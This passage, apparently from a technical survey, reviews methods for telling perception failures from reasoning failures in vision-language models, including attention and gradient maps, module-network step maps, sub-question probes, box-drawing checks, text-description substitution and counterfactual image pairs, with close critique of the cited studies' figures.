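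Other studies have linked attention to accuracy. When Ge and colleagues grouped questions by average attention entropy, accuracy fell from about 76% at an entropy of 5.1 to 65% at 6.8. Scattered (high-entropy) attention may have caused some of these errors. But attention is also more scattered on busy pictures, which are probably harder to read for other reasons. Comparing sharp and scattered maps among equally busy pictures would separate the two explanations.

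The effect is also small for a single answer. Even if half the pictures had been at one extreme and half at the other, a drop from 76% to 65% would correspond to a correlation of only about −0.12. That is still outside the range of −0.047 to 0.024 that Mann and colleagues consider compatible with their data, so the results do disagree, but only about whether the relationship is weak or absent. A scattered map gives a little more reason to doubt the answer but doesn't show what went wrong.

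The clearest contrary result comes from Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, a benchmark of visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding. For 200 multiple-choice items, they measured how much attention the model gave to the correct option's part of the image while it wrote out its reasoning. The correlation with accuracy was 0.34, or 0.41 after they corrected the maps with a generic prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do. When the model answered correctly, the correct option's average share of attention was 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the other options. When it answered wrongly, the option it chose received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17.

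However, these regions are answer options rather than evidence, which in a mental rotation puzzle includes the original shape. Most of the attention may fall on option C only because the model already favors C. If attention merely followed the choice, a wrongly chosen option should have stood out in the same way, and it didn't. Perhaps the model was closer to choosing at random on those items.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models look in the right place but can't reason about what is there. Their figures for wrong answers don't support the first claim, because the model gave the correct option no more attention than the wrong one it picked. It is also puzzling that they report 35.7% accuracy for the quarter of items with the most attention on the correct option, when the model answered 87 of all 200 items (43.5%) correctly. With a positive correlation, that quarter would normally do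 better than average. The correlation deserves some weight, but an independent repetition would make it more convincing.

### From "attended" to "perceived"

Attention weights alone can't show that a model perceived the evidence it attended to. Liu and colleagues write that such a model has perceived the evidence, even when its answer is wrong. If that were true, a map that highlights the evidence would rule out a perception failure, and most of the errors in their study would be failures to reason about the evidence or use it. Cao and colleagues are more careful. They describe coverage as a match in position between attention and target, and treat identifying the content and using it as further requirements.

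Mann and colleagues describe a case in which PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the dog had a red one on. The map had a single tight spot on the dog. They conclude that the model found the dog and failed to connect the idea of a collar with it. But a bright spot the size of the dog doesn't show whether the model registered the collar, which the question depends on.

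In another of their examples, the picture showed three baseball players and the map had three separate bright areas, but the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence. They take the three areas as proof that the vision side had identified three players. But the number of areas depends on where the analyst sets the threshold for "bright", and the map doesn't show that the model treated each area as one player.

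A third case is better evidence for perception. The model attended only to a chair while answering "No" to "Is there a chair?" The question names the object, so the attention could well have come from a match between the word and the object, but it could also have come from the chair being the most prominent thing in the room. Making a second map with a question about something absent, such as a lamp, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the chair were just as bright in the second map, the first would not show whether the model had recognised it.

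*Vision Language Models are Biased* documents many errors in which models give the familiar answer instead of the correct one. Its altered pictures include animals with an extra leg, logos with an extra stripe, flags with a missing star and chessboards with a missing piece. On these pictures and a set of optical illusions and patterned grids, the five models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched what prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. The study also reports that models can attend to the correct region and still answer wrongly.

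When a model answers "four" for a five-legged puma and the map highlights the legs, the model may have detected only four legs, or it may have detected five and answered "four" anyway. The map fits both explanations. For one small model, a trained classifier could tell four legs from five using the image encoder's output in 95.26% of cases, while the complete model scored 49.71%. The encoder's output therefore contained the information, at least in a form that a classifier could use. A map highlighting the legs would have looked the same if that information had been missing.

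The patterned grids pose the same problem without a famous subject. Every cell follows a rule except one, and the models have to count the shapes in the odd cell. They were right 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong counts fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. If a map centres on the odd cell, the model could have miscounted the shapes there or inferred the count from the neighbouring cells. A map spread over the neighbouring cells would be stronger evidence that the model inferred the count, because a model that simply miscounted the shapes would not need those cells.

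Cao and colleagues have the most direct evidence about whether attended targets affect the answer. They ran a deletion test on 115 questions about an object's attributes, measuring the margin between Qwen3-VL-4B's score for the correct option and its score for the strongest rival. Covering the target lowered this margin by 13.32 more than covering an equal area elsewhere. For the 15 questions the model originally got wrong, the extra drop was 1.47, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.38, so the target gave the correct option some support even in these errors.

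The support was about a ninth of the average. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because only a correct answer starts with a lead that it can lose. But the difference is also consistent with the model finding the target and only weakly detecting its colour or material. If the coverage count came from the same 15 errors, the map must have covered the target in at least 13 of them. Yet supplying an enlarged view of the target cut errors on these questions from 15 to 3. The model was probably attending to most of these objects without picking up the detail it needed.

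## Comparing maps between scenes and between reasoning steps

The map of a wrong answer is easier to interpret next to a map of a right answer from the same model. In the best pair, the question and the correct answer stay the same and only the scene changes. For example, an investigator could start from a scene where the model correctly answers "green", then move the ball and the cubes, always keeping the green cube behind the ball and the blue one in front. When the model answers "blue", the investigator compares the two maps.

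In some models, this procedure rules out a misparsed question as the cause of the failure. FiLM computes its multipliers and shifts from the question alone, so they are identical in both scenes. If FiLM had misparsed "the cube behind the red ball", it would probably have answered "blue" in the first scene too.

The investigator needs to compare the maps object by object, because bright spots move with the objects. The evidence can also change while the answer stays the same. Suppose one of two cubes is behind the ball, and the cubes swap places. The answer to "How many cubes are behind the ball?" is still "one", but the evidence is now the other cube. The investigator should therefore run the question's program on each scene to find the evidence.

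Any rearrangement of the scene may change the map, so a third map is useful as a control. It should come from a scene with equally large changes where the model still answers correctly. If this map differs from the original map as much as the map from the failed case does, the difference has little to do with the failure.

### Moving objects until the model fails

Mouselinos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to find such scenes. The agent reads the scene file and the question, then chooses one of 49 moves for each object (seven options along each of two ground axes). It can't add, remove or recolour anything, and its only access to the target model is through that model's answers. The agent earns 1 point for turning a right answer into a wrong one and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if the new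 scene is invalid.

A scene must pass two checks to be valid. The first applies CLEVR's own rules, which keep objects apart, leave a margin so that "left" or "behind" is never ambiguous, and require at least 200 visible pixels per object. The second runs the question's program on the new scene and rejects the scene if the correct answer has changed. Mouselinos and colleagues wanted scenes without hidden objects, but an object with 200 visible pixels can still be partly hidden, as objects are in many of FiLM's ordinary errors.

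The seven models tested include the stacked attention network, FiLM, TbD and MDETR. TbD runs a separate small network for each step of the question's program, and MDETR is an object detector that also answers questions. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models when the agent trained on sets of ten questions. The last column is a control in which a program placed objects at random, with up to 5,000 tries per question, on a set where the agent had succeeded.

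| Model | Original scenes | Agent's scenes | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 72.1 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 95.8 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.7 |
| Model given the scene file | 96.8 | 89.3 | 96.5 |

Random placement hardly ever fooled the models, so the agent's scenes are rare cases that took a directed search to find. The maps from these scenes may not be typical of everyday errors. The agent was less effective when it had to handle more questions at once, and FiLM's average accuracy was 93.8% with sets of 1,000. Questions about counting and whether something exists were the most vulnerable.

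### What changed in the maps

Mouselinos and colleagues compared maps from original scenes with maps from rearranged scenes that led each model to answer incorrectly. They did not include maps from rearranged scenes that the model still answered correctly, although the random placements could have provided many of these.

In the original scenes, the stacked attention network's maps showed the steps between objects that the question required. In the rearranged scenes, the model concentrated on a single final object. Mouselinos and colleagues infer that the classifier lacked features it needed from the other objects. But the network also uses its first round of attention to answer, so a narrow second map doesn't prove that this information was missing.

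FiLM's gradient maps highlighted several irrelevant objects in one example. In another, they highlighted a purple cube along with the spheres the question asked about. The model could have misread the cube's shape, or recognized it as a cube and failed to exclude it. Mouselinos and colleagues write that the root of the failure is "difficult to exactly pin down" for stacked attention and FiLM.

TbD's maps were more specific, matching between the original and rearranged scenes at every step except the last. In one example, attention at that step spread to an irrelevant grey cube. In the other, the question asked about "other" objects, which should have excluded the large yellow ball that the chain started from, but attention spread over many matte objects and peaked near that ball. That peak looks like a misapplied rule and is probably the best evidence of a reasoning failure in any of these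 maps.

Mouselinos and colleagues looked at the objects MDETR detected at each stage. It had classified all of them correctly, so the researchers concluded that its failures came from reasoning. Detected objects are a different kind of evidence from a heatmap, and how much they show depends on how MDETR produces its answers.

*MDETR* (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to draw boxes around only the objects that a text refers to. The model has 100 slots that can each hold one detected object. In the version for GQA, additional slots produce the answer. If the CLEVR version works the same way, correct boxes show what the detection slots found, but the answer slots may have used something else.

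Correct boxes could also be evidence against a reasoning failure. To box only the cube behind the red ball, the detection slots would have to register the objects' positions and apply "behind" correctly. If the model boxed that cube and still answered "blue", a failure to use that result would be a better explanation. For a counting question, the model could have boxed the right objects and miscounted them.

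### Readable scenes are not proof that the model read them

Mouselinos and colleagues ran two further tests to check that the rearranged scenes were not visually difficult. In the first, they ran a separate object detector and attribute classifier on the original and rearranged scenes, and found no pair that differed in the number of objects or their attributes. However, this comparison left out the objects' positions, the only thing the agent had changed.

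In the second test, people saw 20 pairs of scenes, each pair with a question, and judged whether the answer was the same for both scenes. They were right 91% of the time when the answer stayed the same but the rearrangement had fooled a model, and 95% of the time when the answer changed.

Together, the tests make it unlikely that the scenes were unreadable, but they don't show that FiLM or MDETR interpreted them correctly. A network can fail to identify which of two cubes is farther away in a picture where a person can easily tell.

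The model in the last row of the table provides better evidence because it never receives an image. Mouselinos and colleagues gave it the question and a list of every object's size, shape, material, colour and position. The agent still reduced its accuracy from 96.8% to 89.3%, a larger fall than for TbD or MDETR. Rearranging objects can therefore cause failures without any visual error. None of the maps can establish this, because each comes from a model that could also have misread the scene.

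The result doesn't carry over directly to the other models, because the agent trained separately against each one and tended to push objects close together against this one. The model may have failed to distinguish nearly equal coordinates, which is a bit like misjudging positions in a picture. Subtracting its 7.5-point fall from FiLM's 12.3 also doesn't show that perception accounts for the remaining 4.8 points, since the two networks may reason differently.

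### One map for each step of a program

TbD, introduced in *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018), is a neural module network. A program generator turns the question into a sequence of steps, and a small network called a module carries out each one. Most modules pass on a single map with a value between 0 and 1 at every position. The next module multiplies the image features by this map, which suppresses features outside the highlighted region.

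The table shows how the five causes of the answer "blue" would appear in this system. The misparsed question is missing from the table because that error would appear in the program itself, which would have `Relate[front]` instead of `Relate[behind]`.

| Module | What the map should highlight | Causes that would first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| `Attention[sphere]`, then `Attention[red]` | Red ball | None of the five |
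| `Relate[behind]` | Everything behind the ball | Misjudged positions, misapplied "behind" |
| `Attention[cube]` | Green cube | None of the five |
| `Query[color]` | No map | Misread colour, habit |

Finding the first wrong step narrows the search, but each of the two remaining pairs includes a perception failure. `Relate[behind]` receives the ball's map and the image features, then works out the positions and applies the rule in one step. If its map covers the area in front of the ball, either part could have gone wrong. In the earlier analysis, a single map of the whole answer already separated these two pairs, so for this question the step maps mainly help by making a misparse visible. They help more with long questions, where they also show which of several relations failed.

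Comparing maps from many scenes can help explain errors in the `Relate` step. If the module has learned "behind" the wrong way round, it should highlight the area in front of the ball in almost every scene. Misjudged positions, by contrast, should cause errors mainly when two objects are at similar depths or one partly hides the other.

TbD's maps are well suited to comparisons between scenes and between reasoning steps because the value at each position doesn't depend on the others. Softmax makes a map's values sum to one, so a model that gives full attention to one car can give each of two cars only half. A car would then look dimmer in the scene with two, even if the model had recognised it equally well.

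Gradient maps of intermediate steps are less reliable, because the gradient passes backwards through every later step. In an older module network, Mascharka and colleagues made a gradient map for a module that had found a brown cylinder. The map changed when they replaced the next step, a question about colour, with a question about size, even though the earlier module had done the same work both times. TbD's maps can't change in this way, because each module produces its map before the next one runs.

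### Two faults that the step maps revealed

Mascharka and colleagues used the maps to improve TbD. In one scene, the model had to find the object behind a blue object and in front of a large cyan cylinder. With a 14 × 14 grid, the map covered the narrow space between them only roughly, and the model answered "sphere" when the object was a cylinder. With a 28 × 28 grid, the map was sharper and the model answered correctly. The finer grid also raised accuracy on CLEVR from 98.5% to 99.1%. The coarse map suggested that poor resolution caused the error, and the improvement with the finer grid supported that explanation.

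The other fault involved unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour. Mascharka and colleagues trained TbD on the scenes described earlier, in which cubes and cylinders have separate palettes. Its accuracy was 98.8% on new scenes with the same palettes and 75.4% on scenes with the palettes swapped. In one swapped scene, `Attention[cube]` missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, while `Attention[brown]` found every brown object. With the palettes swapped, TbD's probability of correctly identifying an object's shape fell from 0.90 to 0.22, but its probability of correctly identifying colour fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

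This model's main problem was recognising shapes, which the overall accuracy could not show. The model may have missed the cube because the image features did not represent its shape properly, or because the module had learned to use colour as a shortcut for shape even though the features were adequate.

### Modules that do another module's job

This kind of diagnosis relies on every module doing what its name suggests. Mascharka and colleagues checked this for TbD's `Attention` modules by comparing the centres of highlighted regions with the correct objects. The final version had a recall of 0.99 (it found almost all the right objects) and a precision of 0.98 (almost everything it highlighted was right). They didn't include `Relate` in this test or examine failed questions separately.

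Another module network did much worse. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested it in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), on a task in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. They supplied the correct programs, so parsing errors could not affect the results. For 536 examples, they scored each module's selections against the correct boxes, as drawn by annotators. They used F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

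The most accurate module network tested got 71.2% of the answers right but had an F1 of only 0.11. The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the detector's boxes didn't always match the annotators'.

The score is low partly because training rewards only the final answer, so the modules can divide the work differently from what the program specifies. For "All the dogs are black", the program should find every dog and then filter for black ones. In one example, the `find` module left out a dog that wasn't black, so it had already done part of the filtering, but the final answer was still correct. In another example, the output of `find` was meaningless for most boxes, yet the `count` module correctly returned three. That version of `count` had access to the visual features and could identify the objects itself.

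An investigator who looked for the first wrong map would blame `find` in both cases, even though the answers were correct. When an answer is wrong, the same behavior could lead the investigator to blame a step that didn't cause the error. Subramanian and colleagues note that unfaithful modules make it hard to tell which ones caused an error.

Three changes to the modules raised F1 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy to 68.7%. The changes limited what `count` could do, trained `find` and `filter` on examples with known boxes, and hid from each module the words that didn't belong to its step. The modules were still far from reliable, so an investigator should check a module network's maps on correctly answered questions before using them to explain a failure.

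### One map for each written step

A newer version of this idea uses vision-language models that write out their reasoning. These models have no modules, but an investigator can make a map for each sentence. If the model writes "The cube behind the ball is blue", the map for that sentence may show which cube the model used.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, measure how much a region supports a step by blocking the model's attention to that region:

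effect of region k on step S = Σ_t [log p(token t) − log p(token t with region k blocked)]

The sum runs over the tokens in the step. If blocking the blue cube lowers the probability of the word "blue" from 0.8 to 0.2, that word adds log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the effect.

Measuring the effects of 50 regions would require 50 extra runs of the model, so the VSTREAM method estimates them from attention. It learns one weight for each attention head from examples where Kang and colleagues had measured the real effects. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the correlation between estimated and real effects averaged 0.72, compared with 0.40 for ordinary averaged attention. Random scores should average about zero but reached 0.31, so the absolute values are hard to trust. On a second, clearer measure, blocking the five regions that VSTREAM rated highest lowered the log-probability by 1.00, compared with 0.29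 for averaged attention and 0.10 for random choices.

Weak maps are normal for reasoning steps that follow from earlier text and need nothing from the image, such as "2x + 3 = 7, so x = 2", or "So the answer is blue" after the model has named a cube's colour. If such a step has a weaker map than an earlier description, that does not show that the model stopped using the image too soon. It is fairer to compare descriptive sentences in a failed chain with similar sentences in a successful one.

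*Journey Before Destination* (2025) also treats descriptive sentences separately, but it uses Claude 4 Sonnet as a judge, instead of a map, to check the reasoning against the image. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of descriptive sentences that don't match the image. Suppose a model writes "The ball is red. The cube behind it is blue. So the answer is blue." The first two sentences describe the image, and if the second is false, the rate is 50%. That sentence counts as unfaithful perception even if the model recognized both cubes in the image correctly and misapplied "behind".

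### Evidence that reaches the answer through earlier words

A model's answer can also depend strongly on the image when the map for that answer is weak. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the important evidence was a police officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image patches by its direct contribution to the answer. The cap had influenced the answer through words the model had already written, such as "wearing" and "badge". Following only the strongest path of influence raised the cap to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

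Suppose the cap contributes 0.02 directly to the answer and 0.5 to each of those two words, and each word contributes 0.4 to the answer. Each indirect path carries 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the total is 0.42, about twenty times the direct contribution. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, does this for every path at once. If W holds the direct contributions between all pairs of tokens, after scaling, and γ sets how much longer paths count, then

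R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The sum is finite because tokens can contribute only to later ones.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their maps on wrong answers, which most earlier faithfulness tests left out. They removed image patches in order from brightest to dimmest on the map and tracked the likelihood of the model's original response. If the map is faithful, the likelihood falls quickly, so a lower average is better. VTRACE scored 0.398 on wrong answers and 0.333 on correct ones, while the best competing methods scored 0.424 and 0.377. The test covered the full response, including the reasoning, so it does not directly test a map for the word "blue".

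A map that combines all paths shows that the answer depended on the cap, but not which sentence introduced that evidence. To find where the reasoning went wrong, an investigator would also need the maps for individual sentences.

### Wandering and fixation

Kang and colleagues also found that the important regions shifted more between reasoning steps in failed chains than in successful ones. They measured this with tortuosity, the total distance the maps move divided by the distance between the first and last maps. It averaged 25.4 in failed chains and 13.7 in successful ones. After 30% of the reasoning, tortuosity predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. This could be a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause of the failure.

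They also report that, on POPE's questions about whether an object is present, the maps stay fixed on one region when the model hallucinates an absent object and move between regions in what they call reasoning failures. If this pattern were reliable, a sequence of maps could distinguish these two kinds of error, which a single map can't.

The difference in concentration is too small to reliably distinguish hallucinations from reasoning failures. On Kang and colleagues' measure, hallucinations averaged 0.228 and reasoning failures 0.196, with standard deviations of nearly 0.06. If both kinds of error were equally common and the scores roughly normal, the best cutoff would classify only about 61% of errors correctly. They also write elsewhere in the paper that hallucinated text often produces diffuse maps, which is the opposite of fixation.

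The labels are also doubtful, because they depend on whether the object was in the image rather than on a test of what the model detected. If the model misses a chair that is present, this scheme could count the error as a reasoning failure, although it may well be a perception failure.

The maps' movement between reasoning steps may be partly an artefact. Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on examples the model answered correctly, and they acknowledge that its estimates may be less accurate for incorrect reasoning. In failed chains, the estimated effects matched the real ones less closely after about the first 20% of the reasoning. Noisier estimates would make the maps appear to jump around even if the model kept using the same regions. Blocking each region in turn in a sample of failed chains would measure the real effects and show how much of the movement remains.

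## Separating the causes by asking further questions

An investigator can narrow down the causes of a wrong answer by asking the model further questions and comparing its replies, even when the model is closed and commercial. Five tests are common: asking for a single fact, asking for boxes around the objects, replacing the picture with a correct description, replacing it with the model's own description, and repeating the question with a changed picture. Each test relies on replies from the model under investigation, so each can go wrong in its own way.

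### Asking for one fact at a time

Selvaraju and colleagues used this approach in a 2020 study. They took questions from the VQA dataset that need some reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and paid people to write the simpler questions that someone would have to answer first, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" This produced about 132,000 sub-questions. The table shows how Pythia, a leading model of 2018, did on these sub-questions.

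| Main question | Sub-question | Share | Interpretation by Selvaraju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 47.42% | Consistent with good reasoning |
| Right | Wrong | 18.57% | Perception failure, with the right answer probably due to a shortcut or luck |
| Wrong | Right | 20.70% | Reasoning failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | 13.31% | Perception failure, with reasoning unknown |

When Pythia got the main question wrong, it got the sub-question right 61% of the time. Selvaraju and colleagues call these cases clear reasoning failures because they take the sub-questions to supply everything the main question needs. To check this, they gave people the sub-questions and answers without the picture. At least two out of three people could then answer 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% when they had no visual information. So for about one question in ten, the sub-questions probably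 leave something out. The cases labeled reasoning failures also include failures of use, because a model could encode both that the bananas are yellow and that yellow bananas are ripe, yet still default to "no".

A wrong answer to a sub-question is ambiguous too. The model may have misinterpreted the sub-question, or it may have detected the colour but failed to connect it with the word "yellow". Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but count them as perception failures.

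Selvaraju and colleagues also trained Pythia to attend to the same regions for a main question and its sub-questions, a method called SQuINT. They measured consistency, the share of correct main answers that came with a correct sub-answer. In the first version of the paper, consistency rose from 71.86% to 79.63%, but a revision from June 2020 puts the gain at only about 5 points. In the conference version, consistency reached 79.25% with SQuINT and 79.50% with training on the sub-questions but no attention matching. The extra questions therefore explain the gain in consistency, so the gain is not evidence that matching the attention maps helped.

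For the cube behind the red ball, an obvious sub-question is "What colour is the cube at the back?" If the model answers "green", it has detected the colour. If it answers "blue", it may have misidentified the colour, or it may again be relying on a learned association between cubes and blue, which would affect both answers.

A yes-or-no question ("Is the cube at the back green?") avoids that problem but can lead a model to say "yes" whatever it is asked. Vo and colleagues guard against this when they test whether a model recognises a plant, animal, landmark or celebrity. They ask whether the picture shows the correctly named subject, then repeat the question with three false names of the same type. The model passes only if it says "yes" to the true name and "no" to the other three, so a model that always says "yes" fails and one that answers at random passes one time in 16. A similar test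 for the cube should include blue among the false colours.

### Asking for boxes

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. A model can recall that pigs have four legs, but it has to point to places in the picture to draw boxes around the legs.

For questions about whether an object is present, the model's boxes count as correct if one of them overlaps the real object closely enough or, when the object is absent, if the model draws none. Overlap is the area shared by the model's box and the object's true box, divided by the total area they cover, and it has to be at least 0.5. This is strict for small objects. If an object fills a square 20 pixels wide, a box of the right size that is 7 pixels too far to the left scores 0.48 and fails.

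A model's failure to draw a correct box around an object is weak evidence that it failed to perceive the object. On V\*, the benchmark of small targets, InternVL3.5-8B drew a correct box for only 0.5% of questions but answered 52.9% correctly. With more image tokens, it boxed 2.1% correctly and answered 69.6% correctly. It scored 35.1% with no image, so guessing can't explain all of its correct answers. The model evidently got useful information from objects that it could not box accurately.

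Passing the check can also mislead. For counting questions, Ding and colleagues check only the number of boxes, so five boxes on a five-legged pig would pass even if one were on the tail. They also found "ghost boxes", which a model draws where an object was before someone edited it out of the photograph.

A box gives an object's position in the picture but not its colour or its distance from the camera. In the running example, the investigator should ask for boxes around "every green cube" and then "every blue cube". If the model boxes the far cube only when asked for green ones, it has registered the colour. This is better evidence than the model's answer to the sub-question about colour, because a habit of answering "blue" can't determine where the model draws a green cube's box.

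### Replacing the image with a correct description

If the model answers correctly once a text description replaces the image, its reasoning did not cause the failure. An answer that stays wrong suggests that the reasoning is at fault, unless the description left out something the model needed.

The usual flaw is a description that gives the answer away. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on counting questions about edited pictures of familiar things, taken from *Vision Language Models are Biased*. In their description, they named the object, mentioned that someone had edited the picture, and stated the count. Given this description, the model answered every question correctly, but it only had to repeat a number. They found that reasoning errors caused none of the model's failures on these pictures, but the wording of the description almost guaranteed that result.

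The same test is more demanding on MathVerse, a set of geometry problems with text-only versions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 49.5% of the text-only versions correctly when it replied directly and 75.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Many of its errors when replying directly were therefore not caused by misreading the diagram.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, took more care to avoid leaks. Their puzzles resemble those in IQ tests, and their descriptions mention only what is visible, without stating the rule or favouring an answer. Only 209 of the 395 picture puzzles in three suitable categories could be described this way. They left out two other categories, figure rotation and 3-D visualisation, because a text description would either lose spatial detail or reveal the transformation the model is supposed to work out.

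They gave the models both the picture and these descriptions. On puzzles that ask for the next item in a sequence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 38.3% to 66.7%. GPT-4o still missed roughly 10 to 17% of the puzzles in each category. Part of any improvement may come from having the information as text, which language models handle well, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model had misread the picture.

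For the question about the cubes, the description should give distances instead of stating the relation: "The blue cube is 4 metres from the camera, the red ball 6 metres and the green cube 8 metres."

### Replacing the image with the model's own description

Another check is to have the model describe the picture, then answer the question from that description alone. If it now answers correctly, either the description contained enough information or the model guessed correctly. If it answers incorrectly, the description may have left out a detail or the reasoning may have failed. Reading the description usually helps show which.

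Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, used this test on 12,000 school-level chemistry and biology questions. They define

integration gap = accuracy from the model's own description − accuracy from the image

In chemistry, the gap was 5.6 to 10.5 points for the open models they list, and 0.8 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that the open models extract information from pictures but fail to use it when answering directly.

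Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.5% when it answered from the image and 57.2% when it answered from its own description of the image. Telling it to think step by step while it had the image raised the score only to 51.3%, so extra reasoning accounts for little of the gain. With both the description and the image, it scored 50.5%, so adding the image back removed most of the gain.

However, the model reads the question before it writes the description. In one example, the question asks for the functional group circled in a molecule, and the sample description already says that the circle highlights an −OH group, which nearly answers the question. The gap may therefore show that these models answer better when asked to describe the relevant part of a picture, which is not quite the same as reasoning better from facts they had already extracted from it.

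Two other studies found no such advantage. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, had four models describe pictures without knowing the question. The models' average accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower when they answered from the descriptions than when they answered from the images. On MathVerse, Ding and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to list every number and label in the figure without solving the problem, and it scored 49.3% from its own description and 54.1% from the image. The models and subjects differ between these studies, but hiding the question is a likely reason for the disagreement. An investigator can run the test with the question shown and with it hidden. If only the description written with the question shown leads to the right answer, that description may already contain the answer, which is worth checking.

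Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had each model write its description and its answer in a single response, and had another model judge whether the description was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from their published percentages.

| Model | Correct descriptions | Accuracy with a correct description | Accuracy with a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% (18 of 79) |
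| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% (27 of 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% (28 of 32) |

A faulty description usually went with a wrong answer for the two older models, but made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These recent models may use details that they leave out of the description, or work out the answer before they start writing. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn about both possibilities. A faulty description from a recent model is therefore poor evidence of a perception failure.

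The errors that follow correct descriptions, about 9 to 12% for the three strongest models, look more like failures of reasoning or use. This range is approximate because the judge disagreed with human annotators on 7.2% of descriptions.

### Asking the same question about a changed picture

A counterfactual pair tests whether the answer follows what the model registers. Ding and colleagues compare the model's answers C and its boxes A on a picture v and a changed version v′, with the same question q:

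USE = P( C(v, q) ≠ C(v′, q) | A(v, q) differs from A(v′, q) )

This is the share of pairs with changed boxes in which the answer also changes. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B drew different numbers of boxes for the legs of an ordinary pig and those of a pig with an edited leg count, but gave the same number in both answers. That pair counts against the idea that the model uses its boxes to answer. Because the question and any habit attached to it are the same for both pictures, a habit alone can't make the answer change. Calculating the share doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

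Qwen3-VL-8B's answers followed its boxes in 92.2% of pairs for photographs with an object removed, but in only 10.9% for the edited pictures of familiar things. The lower figure fell to 6.3% when Ding and colleagues counted only pairs with correct boxes, so faulty boxes don't explain it.

A high score is less conclusive because the formula counts any change in the answer. If the boxes go from four legs to five and the answer goes from "four" to "three", the pair still counts as the model using the boxes. The investigator should check that the answer changed in the right direction.

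Ding and colleagues also show how a blank picture can mislead. When they replaced the edited pictures with grey ones, 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed. This shows that those answers depended on something in the pictures, but not necessarily on the relevant details. The model gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the edited pictures, but for only 16.6% of the same questions with no picture, so the pictures were triggering its habit of giving that count. For example, a picture of a pig makes "four" likely, however many legs it shows.

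### Combining the tests

*See, Think, Use* (November 2026) combines the boxes and the correct description into a rule for labelling each answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B with at most 256 image tokens and no written reasoning.

| Label | Boxes | Answer from text | Answer from image | Edited objects | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | Either | Right | 2.1% | 22.5% |
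| Right without seeing | Wrong | Either | Right | 2.1% | 36.6% |
| Seen, not used | Right | Right | Wrong | 26.5% | 2.6% |
| Think error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.0% | Not tested |
| See error | Wrong | Either | Wrong | 69.3% | 38.2% |

On the edited objects, the model answered 4.2% of questions correctly, although its boxes were right for 28.6%. By Ding and colleagues' own rule, the model failed to see the object in 72% of its errors, yet they attribute the low accuracy to a failure to use what it saw.

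Both descriptions are partly right, because the rule blames the earliest stage that failed. The model answered 3.0% of the questions correctly when the boxes were wrong, and only 7.4% when they were right. Fixing the perception failures would probably have exposed more failures to use what the model saw. A "see error" therefore means that perception went wrong, but the answer might have been wrong even without that error.

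On V\*, more than half of the correct answers are labelled "right without seeing", mostly because accurate boxes are hard to draw around small objects. Ding and colleagues didn't run the text test on V\* and treated it as passed, so any reasoning errors with correct boxes would be labelled "seen, not used".

The best evidence for these labels is that they predict which repair works. Allowing more image tokens raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* from 59.2% to 82.7%, while written reasoning left it at 58.1%. On MathVerse, written reasoning with a vote among five attempts raised accuracy from 54.1% to 72.5%, while more image tokens raised it only to 56.2%. On the edited objects, both repairs together reached only 10.8%.

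Ding and colleagues then chose a repair for each question based on which test it had failed. As controls, they gave the same questions the opposite repair or randomly assigned the same mix of repairs.

| Repair | V\* | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the failed test | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| Opposite repair | 58.6% | 56.0% |
| Random | 76.8% | 63.7% |

The labels clearly helped on MathVerse. They added less on V\* because most questions there needed more image tokens anyway, and a random choice often provided them. The method used the answer key to decide whether a test had failed, so it can check the diagnosis but can't be deployed as it stands.

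### Borrowing a stronger model

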